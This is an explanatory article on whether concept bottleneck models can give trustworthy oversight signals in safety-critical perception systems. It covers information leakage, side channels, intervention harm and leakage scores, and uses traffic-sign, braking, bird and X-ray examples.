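# Can Concept Bottlenecks Give Trustworthy Oversight Signals in Safety-Critical Perception Systems?

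## What is a concept bottleneck, and what must it do to support oversight?

A concept bottleneck is a layer in a neural network whose units stand for concepts, which are features that a person can name and check, such as "triangular sign" or "pedestrian present". A concept bottleneck model first estimates which concepts are present in the input, then computes its output from those estimates alone. An ordinary image-recognition network instead goes from pixels to answer through a very large number of unnamed quantities, so an engineer who wants to know why a car mistook a roadwork sign for a yield sign will find little in the network that they can interpret.

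Concept bottlenecks are appealing for safety-critical perception, such as interpreting a car's camera or a medical scan, because a person could look at the concepts, notice a mistake and correct it. Most of the research is recent. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on these models, 50 of them from 2025. Over 80% dealt only with images.

### From image to output

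Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, built such a model for German traffic signs, as one component of a system that hands control back to the driver at a construction zone. Suppose the camera delivers a picture x of a roadwork sign. The first part of the network, the encoder g, turns the picture into one value for each of 43 concepts, among them "white", "triangular" and "construction-site symbol". The second part, the head f, receives those values and nothing else, and returns "roadwork". As a formula, the output is

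y = f(g(x)).

A concept reading is the value that the model shows an operator for one concept on one input. Readings can make an error easy to trace. The best version of the traffic-sign model misclassified a single roadwork sign in the test set as "yield". The readings for that picture were correct for the white colour, the red border and the triangle, but the reading for the construction symbol was 0. A white triangle with a red border and no symbol is a yield sign, so the encoder made the error and the head gave the correct answer for the values it received.

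That diagnosis holds only if there is mediation, meaning that the input affects the output only through the named concepts. The structure of f(g(x)) partly ensures this, because everything passes through the concept layer. But the layer outputs numbers, and the structure doesn't guarantee that the number labelled "triangular" carries information about triangles and nothing else.

The design also assumes, as Knab and colleagues explain, that the right answer is independent of the input once the concepts are fixed (y ⊥ x | c), so the concept list has to contain everything in the input that matters for the answer. Traffic signs fit this assumption better than the scene at a busy junction does, because their designers assembled them from a small set of shapes, colours and symbols.

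### How the two parts learn

Training needs examples labelled with both the correct output and the correct concept values. People can supply the concept values, or developers can take them from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text. Using a vision-language model saves expensive expert labour, but the resulting system may do well on its task while predicting the concepts poorly. On synthetic images of simple coloured shapes, *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) reports that one model of this kind, LF-CBM, reached an F1 score (a measure of detection quality with a maximum of 1) of 0.96 on the task but only 0.57 on the concepts. A model with full concept annotation scored 0.99 on both.

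The three usual training regimes go back to Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, the paper from which the current line of work descends. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the true concept values from the image, and the head separately learns to predict the output from the true concept values. The two parts meet only when the model goes into use. In sequential training the encoder learns in the same way, but the head then learns from the encoder's predictions, mistakes included. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to make a single sum as small as possible:

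task loss + λ × concept loss.

The task loss measures how far f(g(x)) is from the correct output, the concept loss measures how far g(x) is from the true concept values, and the developer chooses the weight λ. If λ is 0, the concept labels have no effect and the result is an ordinary network. A very large λ comes close to sequential training. Errors in the final output change the encoder only in joint training, so only joint training can shift a concept unit away from the concept it is named for to improve the output.

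A second design choice is whether the head receives binary or continuous concept values. For each concept, the encoder typically produces an unbounded score, which a standard function converts to a probability. If the developer applies a threshold so that the head receives only 0 or 1, the concepts are hard. If the head receives the probability or the raw score, they are soft. Some papers, including *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025), use "soft" only for probabilities and call the raw-score version a logit model. The traffic-sign model uses hard concepts, with a threshold of 0.5, but most published models use continuous values.

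Soft concepts have the advantage of preserving uncertainty: 0.55 and 0.99 both round to "present", but they should not always lead to the same decision. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a toy dataset in which uncertainty about the concept indicated the right class. A model with hard concepts got 52% of the answers right, about chance, while one with soft concepts got over 99%. The drawback is that a soft value can hold more information than a yes or no, which allows leakage, meaning information in the concept layer beyond what the true concept values contain.

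### The knee and bird experiments of 2020

Researchers tried the basic idea of a concept bottleneck on faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary networks then overtook it in accuracy. Koh and colleagues revived it in 2020 with a simple method. They resized one layer of an existing network to have exactly one unit per concept, and added a loss that trains each unit to predict its concept.

They tested the method on two collections of images. The first held 36,369 knee X-rays, and the model had to predict the severity of osteoarthritis in each on a four-step scale from 0 to 3. Its ten concepts were features that radiologists grade, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second held 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts for features such as wing colour and beak shape. The table gives the errors on test images. For the knees, the measure is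 root-mean-square error (RMSE), roughly the typical distance from the correct grade.

| Model | Knee X-rays (RMSE) | Birds (share misclassified) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the knees the bottleneck cost nothing. On the birds it did cost something, though joint training recovered most of the loss.

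The paper became influential for its next experiment, which tested interventions. An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with another, usually the true one, and recomputes the output. Koh and colleagues simulated a helpful expert by copying true values from the dataset into the concept layer. On the knee X-rays, supplying true values for two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models also improved, but a large gain required correcting several groups of concepts, partly because the order of correction was random. On the X-rays, independent training did slightly worse than the other regimes without corrections, but best when all ten concepts were replaced. This is consistent with how it works, since its head was trained on true concept values.

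These early results come from networks that are modest in size by today's standards, and no radiologist or birdwatcher took part in the corrections. The bird results also assume an expert who never errs. Still, the results established that a concept layer need not ruin accuracy and that correct concept values can improve the output. In more recent work, the size of that improvement depended on the model. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) repeated the correction experiment with models that were also penalized for surplus information in the concept layer, and their accuracy rose with every group of concepts corrected. Models with hard concepts started far lower and gained slowly, catching up only after a large share of the concepts had been corrected. An operator with time for only one or two corrections would benefit least from the hard-concept models.

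### Three uses and four requirements

An operator, an engineer or a regulator might want three different things from a concept layer.

Auditing happens before deployment. The auditor has plenty of time and a test set with known answers, and checks whether the system bases its outputs on the right features across the full range of intended conditions. Monitoring happens during operation, when the true values are unavailable. A person or an automatic check watches the readings for problems. For example, Costa de Araujo and colleagues propose a rule that every sign must have exactly one shape, so a reading of both "round" and "triangular" raises a flag. Correcting a live decision, where the operator changes a reading and relies on the new output, is the most demanding use.

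The EU's AI Act requires abilities of this sort. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and intervene or stop the system. Overriding and stopping do not require concepts. Someone who recognises a roadwork sign, for example, can reject the output "yield" directly. Correcting a concept is useful only where the concept is easier to judge than the output, as it is for an amateur who can tell a bird's wing colour but not its species.

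For the three uses to work, four things have to be true.

1. The decision runs through the concepts. If it also runs through something else, the readings are at best part of the explanation.
2. The readings mean what they say. "Construction-site symbol" should respond to the symbol, and not to orange cones that happened to stand beside it in the training pictures.
3. A correction has the expected effect. Setting a wrong reading to its true value should move the output towards the right answer, or at least not away from it.
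4. People can use the readings in the time they have.

Auditing depends mainly on the first two. Monitoring adds the fourth whenever a person does the watching, and live correction needs all of them.

Researchers have paid least attention to the fourth. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) drew three aims from the original paper: seeing which concepts matter for the output, predicting the output from the concepts alone, and improving the output by supplying true concept values. All three concern the model rather than the person viewing the display. In 2026, Knab and colleagues found that user studies were still scarce.

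Yet oversight often fails because of the person doing it. The EU's data protection supervisor warned that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself ensure better outcomes (EDPS, 2025). The same guidance, quoted in Radical Compliance's *Keeping Humans in the AI Loop*, describes real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, because the operator can step in before the output takes effect. In a moving car, the operator may have a second or two to do so.

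### Why accurate readings are not enough

Concept accuracy is the share of a concept layer's readings that match the labels in a test set. Low accuracy certainly disqualifies a layer, but high accuracy does not guarantee that it can serve any of the three uses. Accuracy is still the obvious evidence to offer for a layer. Developers can compute it easily, and the 2020 bird models did well on it, with only about 3% of readings wrong.

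An auditor can't rely on concept accuracy alone, because a network can predict the concepts and the output side by side from the same image, with no path from one to the other. Koh and colleagues trained such a multitask network as a comparison, and it had the lowest error of all the models on the bird task, 16.2%. Even if its concept predictions were perfect, changing one would not change the output. Models that claim to have a bottleneck can have the same problem. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) notes that ECBM, a recent concept-based design, predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. For that reason it scores almost zero on two published measures of leakage, so an auditor who checked only concept accuracy and leakage could pass a model whose concept predictions do not drive its decisions.

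An average error rate of 3% is a problem for monitoring because, over 112 concepts, it means three or four wrong readings on a typical photograph, and the operator does not know which ones. The average also makes the model look better than it is, because most concepts are absent from most birds. Only about one label in ten is positive, so a model that always answered "absent" would be right about 90% of the time.

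The bird labels describe species, not individual photographs. If more than half of the labels for crows recorded black wings, every crow photograph was labelled as having black wings. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) points out that some pictures therefore carry labels for features that are out of sight. A model could be marked correct for predicting "striped chest" on a bird with its back to the camera, presumably by recognising the species and inferring the chest pattern from it. An operator who took that prediction as a description of what the camera captured would be mistaken, and the accuracy figure would not reveal the error. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) tested models that used labels from vision-language models and likewise found no strong correlation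 between concept accuracy and other measures of concept quality.

Models with identical readings can benefit differently from live correction. In one of their knee experiments, Koh and colleagues replaced the head, a small three-layer network, with a single linear layer. In the independent and sequential models, this change does not affect the encoder, so the readings stay the same, and task accuracy before correction was also similar. But corrections helped less with the linear head, and the researchers could not say why. In a joint model with λ set to 0.01, which put little weight on the concepts, supplying the true values slightly increased the error. Part of the explanation may be that a head trained on the encoder's predictions has never received true values as input, so a correction gives it unfamiliar input.

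Soft concepts also complicate correction, because no single score means "present". For the bird models whose heads took raw scores, the researchers represented "present" with the 95th percentile of the training scores. When they fed probabilities to the joint model's head instead, corrections worked better, but the error without correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They concluded that task and concept accuracy together are not enough to predict how well intervention will work.

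In all of these experiments, the simulated expert also did not have to notice that a reading was wrong, which is the hardest part of the job. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* prepared a bird model for human participants by cutting the 112 concepts to six, rewording the labels, and keeping only photographs in which every relevant part of the bird was clearly visible. A driver or a radiologist cannot count on a display that simple or a view that clear.

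## How can information bypass the named concepts?

A model can predict every concept correctly and still base its decision on information that none of them describes. Suppose a car's camera records three equally likely kinds of scene: no pedestrian, a pedestrian standing on the pavement, and a pedestrian stepping into the road. The car should brake only when a pedestrian is stepping into the road. Its model has one soft concept, "pedestrian present", and its head triggers braking when that concept's value is above 0.8.

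| Scene | Reading | Display (threshold 0.5) | Does the car brake? | Does it brake once an operator enters the true value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pedestrian | 0.05 | no | no | no |
| Standing | 0.60 | yes | no | yes |
| Stepping out | 0.95 | yes | yes | yes |

The displayed concept and the braking decision are correct in all three scenes, so an accuracy test would not reveal a problem. But the displayed "yes" does not explain the decision, because the car brakes in one "yes" scene and drives on in another. The decision depends on the gap between 0.60 and 0.95. A pedestrian is present at both values, and the gap encodes whether the pedestrian is stepping out, which is not one of the listed concepts.

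An operator who sees a value of 0.60 for a pedestrian in plain view might reasonably raise it to 1. The head then receives a value above 0.8, and the car brakes needlessly. Entering the true value in every scene raises the error rate from zero to one in three. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) calls such a rise in expected error "intervention harm".

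The leak can be measured with mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. The car should brake one time in three, so the uncertainty about braking is 0.92 bits. The true value of "pedestrian present" removes only 0.25 bits, because the car should never brake when the street is empty but should brake half the time when someone is there. The soft reading removes all 0.92 bits, and the difference of 0.67 bits is leakage.

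### Surplus detail in soft values

A yes-or-no value can hold at most one bit, but a probability can carry more because it can take any number of values above 0.5, all of which display as "yes". Training only requires the value to predict the concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that a unit could, in principle, encode the entire input and still meet this requirement.

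Joint training trains the encoder to use this spare room if doing so improves the output. In May 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues tested for this effect with the narrowest possible bottleneck, training models on the knee X-rays from the 2020 experiments with only one of the ten concepts at a time. They compared each model with an "oracle", a head that received the true value of that concept. A model that based its output only on the concept should do about as well as the oracle.

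The joint models did much better than the oracle, with a typical error in the severity grade of 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept, against 0.59 to 0.80. The joint error with all ten concepts was 0.42, so a single unit named after one feature of the knee already held most of the model's information about severity. Sequential models (0.56 to 0.76) and independent models (0.58 to 0.79) stayed fairly close to the oracle. The researchers suggested that independent training might be the only regime that works as intended.

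A month later, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark et al., 2021) showed that leakage does not require joint training. The task was to classify pictures of handwritten digits as odd or even, using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test pictures, so the true value of both concepts was always "no", which reveals nothing about parity. They trained the model sequentially with soft concepts, and the head scored 69% instead of the expected 50%.

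The leak was a by-product of ordinary classification. A classifier's probability depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". Pictures that are all "not a 4" still lie at different distances from that boundary, and those distances reflect the shape of the digit. The "is a 4" reading correlated with the main direction in which the pictures vary (−0.72), and that direction alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy.

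Lockhart and colleagues repeated the parity test in 2022 and got 67% with soft concepts and 51% with hard ones. They also showed the effect in a simpler test, using four clusters of points on a plane, arranged so that the concept contains no information about the class. A model with soft concepts still classified 86% of the points correctly, while one with hard concepts got 50%.

How much information leaks depends on engineering choices unrelated to the concepts, such as whether the model passes on probabilities or unbounded scores. On another artificial dataset, Mahinpei and colleagues found that a model given the true concept values predicted the output correctly 74.5% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89.5% with soft probabilities and 95.9% with unbounded scores, close to the 99.3% of a network that used the input directly. Good task accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are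 relevant. For example, a model's score for "increased tremors" could predict Parkinson's disease well even if tremors themselves do not.

The same researchers also tested meaningless concepts. They divided the space of digit pictures with random planes and used the side each picture fell on as a concept. With 100 such concepts, the head predicted parity correctly 92% of the time from soft values and 78% from hard ones. (*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) states the reverse, that hard concepts leak more.) The true concept values contain the information behind the 78%, so it is not leakage in the sense used here. But it shows that a long list of yes-or-no answers can describe a picture quite well even if no single answer means anything.

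### Information about one concept stored in another

In the braking example, the reading for a listed concept held the value of an unlisted one. Mahinpei and colleagues produced this effect under controlled conditions. They drew three independent random numbers, x, y and z, and defined a concept for whether each one is positive. The task was to predict whether at least two of the numbers are positive. The network received only seven scrambled functions of the numbers as input. The researchers trained it on the concepts and the task jointly, with concept labels for only x and y.

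The researchers measured performance by AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. A separate network that received the true concept values for x and y scored 0.875 on the task. The concept model scored 0.999, so it must also have obtained the sign of z. The researchers could predict that sign from each concept unit with an AUC of about 0.75, even though x and y are independent of z. The units still predicted their own concepts with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98, so a display of their readings would have looked normal.

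Supplying the missing label reduced the mixing but did not end it. In a model trained on all three concepts, each unit still predicted the other two concepts with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67. Parisini and colleagues suggest that such redundancy can help a model, because the head can recover a badly predicted concept from the other readings. It does not help an operator, though. If the developers of the braking system add "stepping out" as a second concept but the head still takes that information from the "pedestrian present" reading, correcting the new concept might do nothing.

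Parisini and colleagues define the two kinds of leakage using mutual information, I, where c is a concept's true value and ĉ is the model's value for it. Concepts-task leakage occurs when the model's value for a concept shares more information with the output y than the true value does, I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y). Interconcept leakage occurs when the model's values for two concepts share more information with each other than the true values do, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ). In the braking example, the first inequality is 0.92 > 0.25.

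A model may also predict a concept using parts of the image that the concept does not describe. Margeloiu and colleagues examined this with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a prediction. In both joint and independent bird models, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. For "leg colour", none of three mapping methods highlighted the leg. The researchers doubted that saliency methods suit these models, but *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) also concluded from saliency maps that a model need not see a part of the bird to predict a concept about it. Sinha and Zhang describe more direct evidence from masking experiments, in which models still predicted concepts after researchers covered the relevant part of the image.

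An encoder can use the wrong pixels without leaking information. For example, it could infer the wing pattern from the rest of the bird and output only a yes or no, which would give the head nothing extra. But if it outputs a soft value instead, that value can easily contain information about the other parts of the bird.

### How concept embeddings make room for unnamed information

Some newer designs represent each concept with a vector, or list of numbers, instead of a single number. The best known is the concept embedding model, which *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) proposed to keep accuracy high when the concept list is incomplete. The model works in four steps.

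1. A network turns the picture into an internal code. For each concept, two small layers turn that code into two vectors of m numbers each: c⁺, which stands for the concept being present, and c⁻, which stands for its absence.
2. A scoring function takes both vectors and returns the probability p that the concept is present. This is the concept reading.
3. The model mixes the two vectors in proportion to the reading: ĉ = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻.
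4. The head receives the mixed vectors of all k concepts, which makes k × m numbers.

In one of the bird experiments, the head received 448 numbers, 16 for each of 28 concepts, whereas an ordinary bottleneck would have passed on only 28. To correct a concept, an operator sets p to 1 or 0, which selects c⁺ or c⁻. Training includes random corrections of this kind so that the head learns to respond to them.

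The two vectors can carry unnamed information because only p has a label to match. The scoring function computes p from a single weighted sum of the 2m numbers in the vectors, so the concept label constrains only that sum. Other combinations of the numbers can vary freely from picture to picture.

Suppose the braking system used this design with m = 2. Let c⁺ be (1, 0) for a standing pedestrian and (1, 1) for one stepping out, and let the scoring function ignore the second number. The reading can then be 0.99 in both scenes while the head uses the second number to decide whether to brake. The operator no longer has the odd-looking 0.60 as a clue, and rounding the reading to 1 does not remove the extra information. Correcting the reading, however, now does no damage, because setting p to 1 for the standing pedestrian selects (1, 0) and the car still does not brake.

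This combination helps explain why researchers disagree about these models. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the models matched or beat ordinary networks in accuracy and responded well to corrections. When they plotted the vectors for "has white wings", the vectors formed separate groups for birds with and without white wings, and clustered by species within each group. They took this clustering as a sign of richer meaning, whereas Parisini and colleagues treat the same kind as leakage.

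For oversight, the second interpretation is more convincing. Parisini and colleagues note that in the original experiments, removing up to 90% of the bird concepts left task accuracy essentially unchanged. If the decisions depended on the named concepts, removing most of them should have lowered accuracy. In a single training run, *Measuring What Matters* also found almost twice as much concepts-task leakage in a concept embedding model as in an ordinary bottleneck.

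In these models, a correction may improve the output even if the head does not use the concept properly. Corrections during training always select the vector that matches the true concept value, so the model can learn to store more information about the output in that vector than in the other. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage. They found it on the bird data and one synthetic dataset, but not on three others. Where it occurs, a correction may improve the output because it selects the vector with more information about the output.

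Concept whitening, an earlier design, could also represent a concept with more than one number, and it tried to keep concepts separate by removing correlations between them. Mahinpei and colleagues tested it on the digits 1 to 6, with the concepts "is a 1" and "is a 2", and left "is a 3" unlabelled. The model passed its designers' purity checks, yet the researchers could predict any of the three concepts from any of the concept dimensions. This is possible because uncorrelated quantities can still carry a great deal of information about each other.

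### Side channels, leakage and plain error

A side channel is an extra path that developers deliberately add, so that the head computes y = f(ĉ, z), where z is a set of unlabelled numbers derived from the input. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe an extreme case with a single extra unit that contains the answer. A linear head can put all its weight on that unit. The concepts then play no part in the decision, even though the concept readings may all be correct and anyone can inspect the head's weights. They also count concept embedding models as side-channel designs, although in those models the unnamed information is inside vectors named after the concepts.

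Adding a side channel does not necessarily keep extra information out of the named units. Mahinpei and colleagues added a spare, unlabelled unit to their model with the missing concept z, to see whether it would take up the extra information instead. Across repeated runs, the spare unit did not reliably pick up z (its AUC was 0.4 ± 0.4), and the two named units still predicted z with AUCs of about 0.7. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested models with many unlabelled units and found that correcting concepts barely changed the models' accuracy.

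A side channel can contribute to the prediction even when the concept list is complete. Debot and Marra give the example of a task whose answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear head cannot compute that rule from the two concept values alone, so the model needs the side channel to predict correctly.

Leakage, side channels and concept errors require different remedies. The braking example in the table helps distinguish them. In each row, the car correctly drives past the standing pedestrian.

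| | Displayed concept | Why the car does not brake | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept error | no | The head receives a wrong reading | Comparing readings with labels |
| Leakage | yes | The reading is 0.60 and not 0.95 | Comparing the information in the readings with that in the true values |
| Side channel | yes | A separate, unnamed number says "standing" | Inspecting the design |

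A concept error normally makes the predicted concept less informative about the output than the true concept would be. But errors can also leak information about the output. For example, a hard concept might be "no" for every standing pedestrian and "yes" only for those stepping out. Even if it is wrong in a third of all scenes, the head can use it to determine exactly when to brake. A threshold alone therefore can't stop leakage if the encoder has learned from the task. The hard models of Parisini and colleagues avoid this problem because their encoders are also trained separately from the task.

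A side channel is at least separate from the concepts, so an engineer can replace z with a fixed value and count how many decisions change. Leaked information is encoded in the same numbers as the concept, so an engineer cannot replace it separately.

### Why an incomplete concept list encourages every route

A concept list is incomplete when the input contains information about the right output that the true concept values lack, that is, when I(y; x | c) > 0. In the braking example, this quantity is 0.67 bits. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. If the cancer has spread, the right treatment depends on facts about the whole body that no biopsy concept describes. Training then favours a model that encodes any available clue about the spread in its predicted values for the biopsy concepts.

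A short calculation shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose both losses are cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the truth. If the "pedestrian present" reading were 0.95 for both kinds of pedestrian, the head could do no better than chance at choosing between braking and driving on, and the average task loss could not fall below 0.46. If the standing pedestrian's reading is lowered to 0.60, a head that responds sharply enough to the difference can bring that loss close to zero, while the average concept loss rises by 0.15. In joint training, the leak therefore lowers the total loss whenever λ, the weight on the concept loss, is below about 3.

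A larger λ does not remove the incentive to leak information. The encoder could lower the reading to 0.90, which adds only 0.018 to the concept loss, and the head could place its braking threshold between 0.90 and 0.95. This leak still reduces the total loss for λ up to about 25, and it is harder to notice on a display. Real networks cannot exploit arbitrarily small gaps, but the calculation is consistent with the results of Parisini and colleagues, who found that stronger concept supervision reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. Incomplete concept lists produced more leakage in 14 of their 15 comparisons.

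The incentive is even stronger with embeddings and side channels. Neither the spare numbers in an embedding nor the side channel z has a label to match, so the model can store the missing information there without raising the concept loss.

Because most real concept lists are incomplete, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), one of the designers of concept embedding models, defends some leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that leakage can be benign if the unnamed information stays separate from the component that a correction changes, as in the two-number pedestrian vector. However, Verghese and colleagues proved that a correction can still do unlimited damage in a model that meets one of the proposed conditions for benign leakage exactly and the other almost exactly. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that the concepts in such a model only partly explain its decisions.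 An operator watching the braking system would still see the same "yes" whether a pedestrian is standing or stepping out.

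## How can an auditor test whether the concepts carry the decision?

Two models can predict every concept and every output correctly and still reach their decisions in different ways. Parisini and colleagues trained such a pair on 3dshapes, a collection of computer-generated pictures of a solid object between coloured walls. Each model predicted six yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the object is small, and sorted the pictures into twelve classes. Both models had concept and task accuracies of 1.000. The researchers then replaced all six predicted values with the true ones. One model still classified every picture correctly, while the accuracy of the other fell to about 33%.

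An operator would have seen no difference on the display, because the readings, once rounded to yes or no, already matched the true values. The second model must have based its decisions on the unrounded numbers behind the display. Its concept loss had a weight λ of only 0.01, against 0.1 for the first model.

Parisini and colleagues summarise the damage in an intervention score:

An auditor can compute S, the accuracy of a new head trained on true concept values minus the accuracy of the model's own head when it receives true concept values.

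The first model scores 0.000 and the second 0.674. An auditor could not have worked out which model had which score from their accuracy figures.

High task accuracy is also weak evidence that the concepts carry the decision. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) examined concept layers added to an already trained network, and compared the learned concepts with random combinations of the network's internal values used in their place. The learned concepts gave only marginally better accuracy than the same number of random ones. With enough random combinations, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck.

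### Scoring the surplus information

The previous section described two kinds of leakage as inequalities between amounts of mutual information. Parisini and colleagues turn each inequality into a score between 0 and 1. H(y) stands for the entropy of the output, which is the uncertainty about it in bits before anyone looks at the concepts. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ; y)/H(y)).

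The score is the share of the uncertainty about the output that the model's value for the concept removes, minus the share that the true value removes. If the difference is negative, the model has learned the concept badly, and the score is set to zero.

In the braking example, the soft reading removes all 0.918 bits of uncertainty, while the concept's true value removes only 0.252 bits. CTL is therefore (0.918 − 0.252)/0.918 = 0.73, which means that nearly three quarters of the information the head uses comes from something other than the named concept.

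The interconcept leakage score (ICL) makes the same comparison for a pair of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

If the car also had the concept "wet road", and rain did not affect where pedestrians stand, the true values of the two concepts would share no information. Any information that the two readings shared would then count as leakage.

Researchers usually report CTL averaged over all concepts, which can hide a serious leak in one of them. If the braking system had 112 concepts and only "pedestrian present" leaked, with a CTL of 0.73, the average would be about 0.007. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage was often uneven across the concepts of one model, so an auditor should ask for each concept's score.

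To test whether the leakage scores predict behaviour, the researchers trained dozens of models in each of eight settings and compared the scores with the intervention score S. The settings were three synthetic datasets in two versions each, the bird photographs, and a set of skin-lesion images. They also tested the older Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed in 2023. To compute it, an auditor trains a small network for every pair of concepts to predict the true value of one from the model's value for the other. The auditor then checks whether the prediction is better than the other concept's true value would allow.

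| Score | Correlation with S, lowest to highest | Settings with a statistically significant correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | 0.49 to 0.84 | 8 of 8 |
| ICL | 0.41 to 0.86 | 5 of 8 |
| OIS | −0.06 to 0.82 | 3 of 8 |

CTL did best, which suggests that the surplus information models store is mainly about the output and only secondarily about other concepts. OIS also scored hard models, which have no leakage by construction, about the same as leaky ones, and its value changed considerably when researchers recomputed it for the same model.

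The CTL correlation was lowest, at 0.49, for the skin lesions, the only medical images in the comparison. At that level, CTL accounts for about a quarter of the variation in S. CTL can therefore help a developer choose between two versions of a model, but it is a poor predictor of how much corrections would harm a particular medical system.

Parisini and colleagues also used the scores to look for the causes of leakage. Besides incomplete concept lists, they identified three:

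- Weak concept supervision. Raising λ helps only up to a point: above roughly 10, some models failed to learn the task, and in others leakage increased again.
- Values that can hold more than the concept needs. Models that passed raw scores to the head leaked more than models that passed probabilities, even at the best λ for each.
- A head that is too simple. When the researchers changed the tasks so that a linear head could not compute the answer from the true concepts, leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons. Training then pushes the encoder to do the missing part of the computation and store the result in the concept values.

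The last finding means that a linear head may have less trustworthy inputs when the rule is more complicated than a weighted sum. This is awkward for auditors, who tend to prefer linear heads because anyone can read their weights.

### Where a leakage score goes wrong

An auditor has to estimate mutual information from a limited number of examples. Parisini and colleagues use a standard method based on the distances between neighbouring data points. Its bias depends on how many numbers make up each value, so they could not fairly subtract the information in a yes-or-no label from the information in a 16-number concept embedding. They could therefore compare embedding models only with each other, not with the true concepts.

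Scoring only the displayed probabilities of an embedding model would mislead an auditor. As concept supervision increased, leakage in the probabilities fell, but the vectors that the head receives held more information about other concepts.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a measure that takes all the concepts together:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

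This measure is how much information the predicted concept values add about the output when all the true values are already known. To estimate it, an auditor trains one classifier to predict the output from the true values and another to predict it from the true and predicted values together, then subtracts the second classifier's average loss from the first's. The measure can detect a leak spread across several predicted values. For example, if the car should brake when two predicted values are both slightly high or both slightly low, neither value alone may contain any extra information about the output, so CTL could be zero for both.

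The estimate is too low if the second classifier is too weak to find the leaked pattern, and too high if the first is too weak to learn the proper rule. Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data with 30 known levels of leakage. The estimates fell as the true leakage fell in nearly every configuration, but how steadily depended on the type of classifier. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most dependable. Some estimates from the smallest setting were negative, which is impossible for a real amount of information.

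Unsuitable concept labels can make Makonnen and colleagues' measure useless. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the usual bird labels describe whole species, and that each species has its own set. The labels therefore determine the species, so H(y | c) is zero and the measure would be zero for any model, however much it leaked.

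Saralajew and colleagues trained several classifiers on the true concept values alone, using the original labels for individual photographs. The best classifier identified the species 37.5% of the time, whereas reported accuracy for concept models is commonly above 70%. A gap this large needs an explanation, though part of it may be legitimate, because only one person labelled each picture and yes-or-no labels don't record the degree to which a feature is present. The researchers treat 37% as a rough reference, not a ceiling.

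An auditor can try to reconstruct a model's predictions from its displayed readings, without needing any true concept labels. This failed for concept embedding models because the embeddings held class information that the readings lacked.

A model can also get an excellent leakage score by not using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* tested several designs on computer-drawn robots of two fictional types. The researchers chose which body parts determine a robot's type and how, so they could trace each failure to its cause. In one setting, they labelled only the foot shapes that appeared in the training pictures, although 40% of the test robots had other foot shapes. The table gives average leakage in that setting, from a single training run.

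| Design | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM (uncertain concepts as probability distributions) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM (energy-based model) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

ECBM looks best by a wide margin, but it is the design that predicts the label from the image and uses its concept values only after someone intervenes. An auditor must therefore first establish that the head uses the values being scored.

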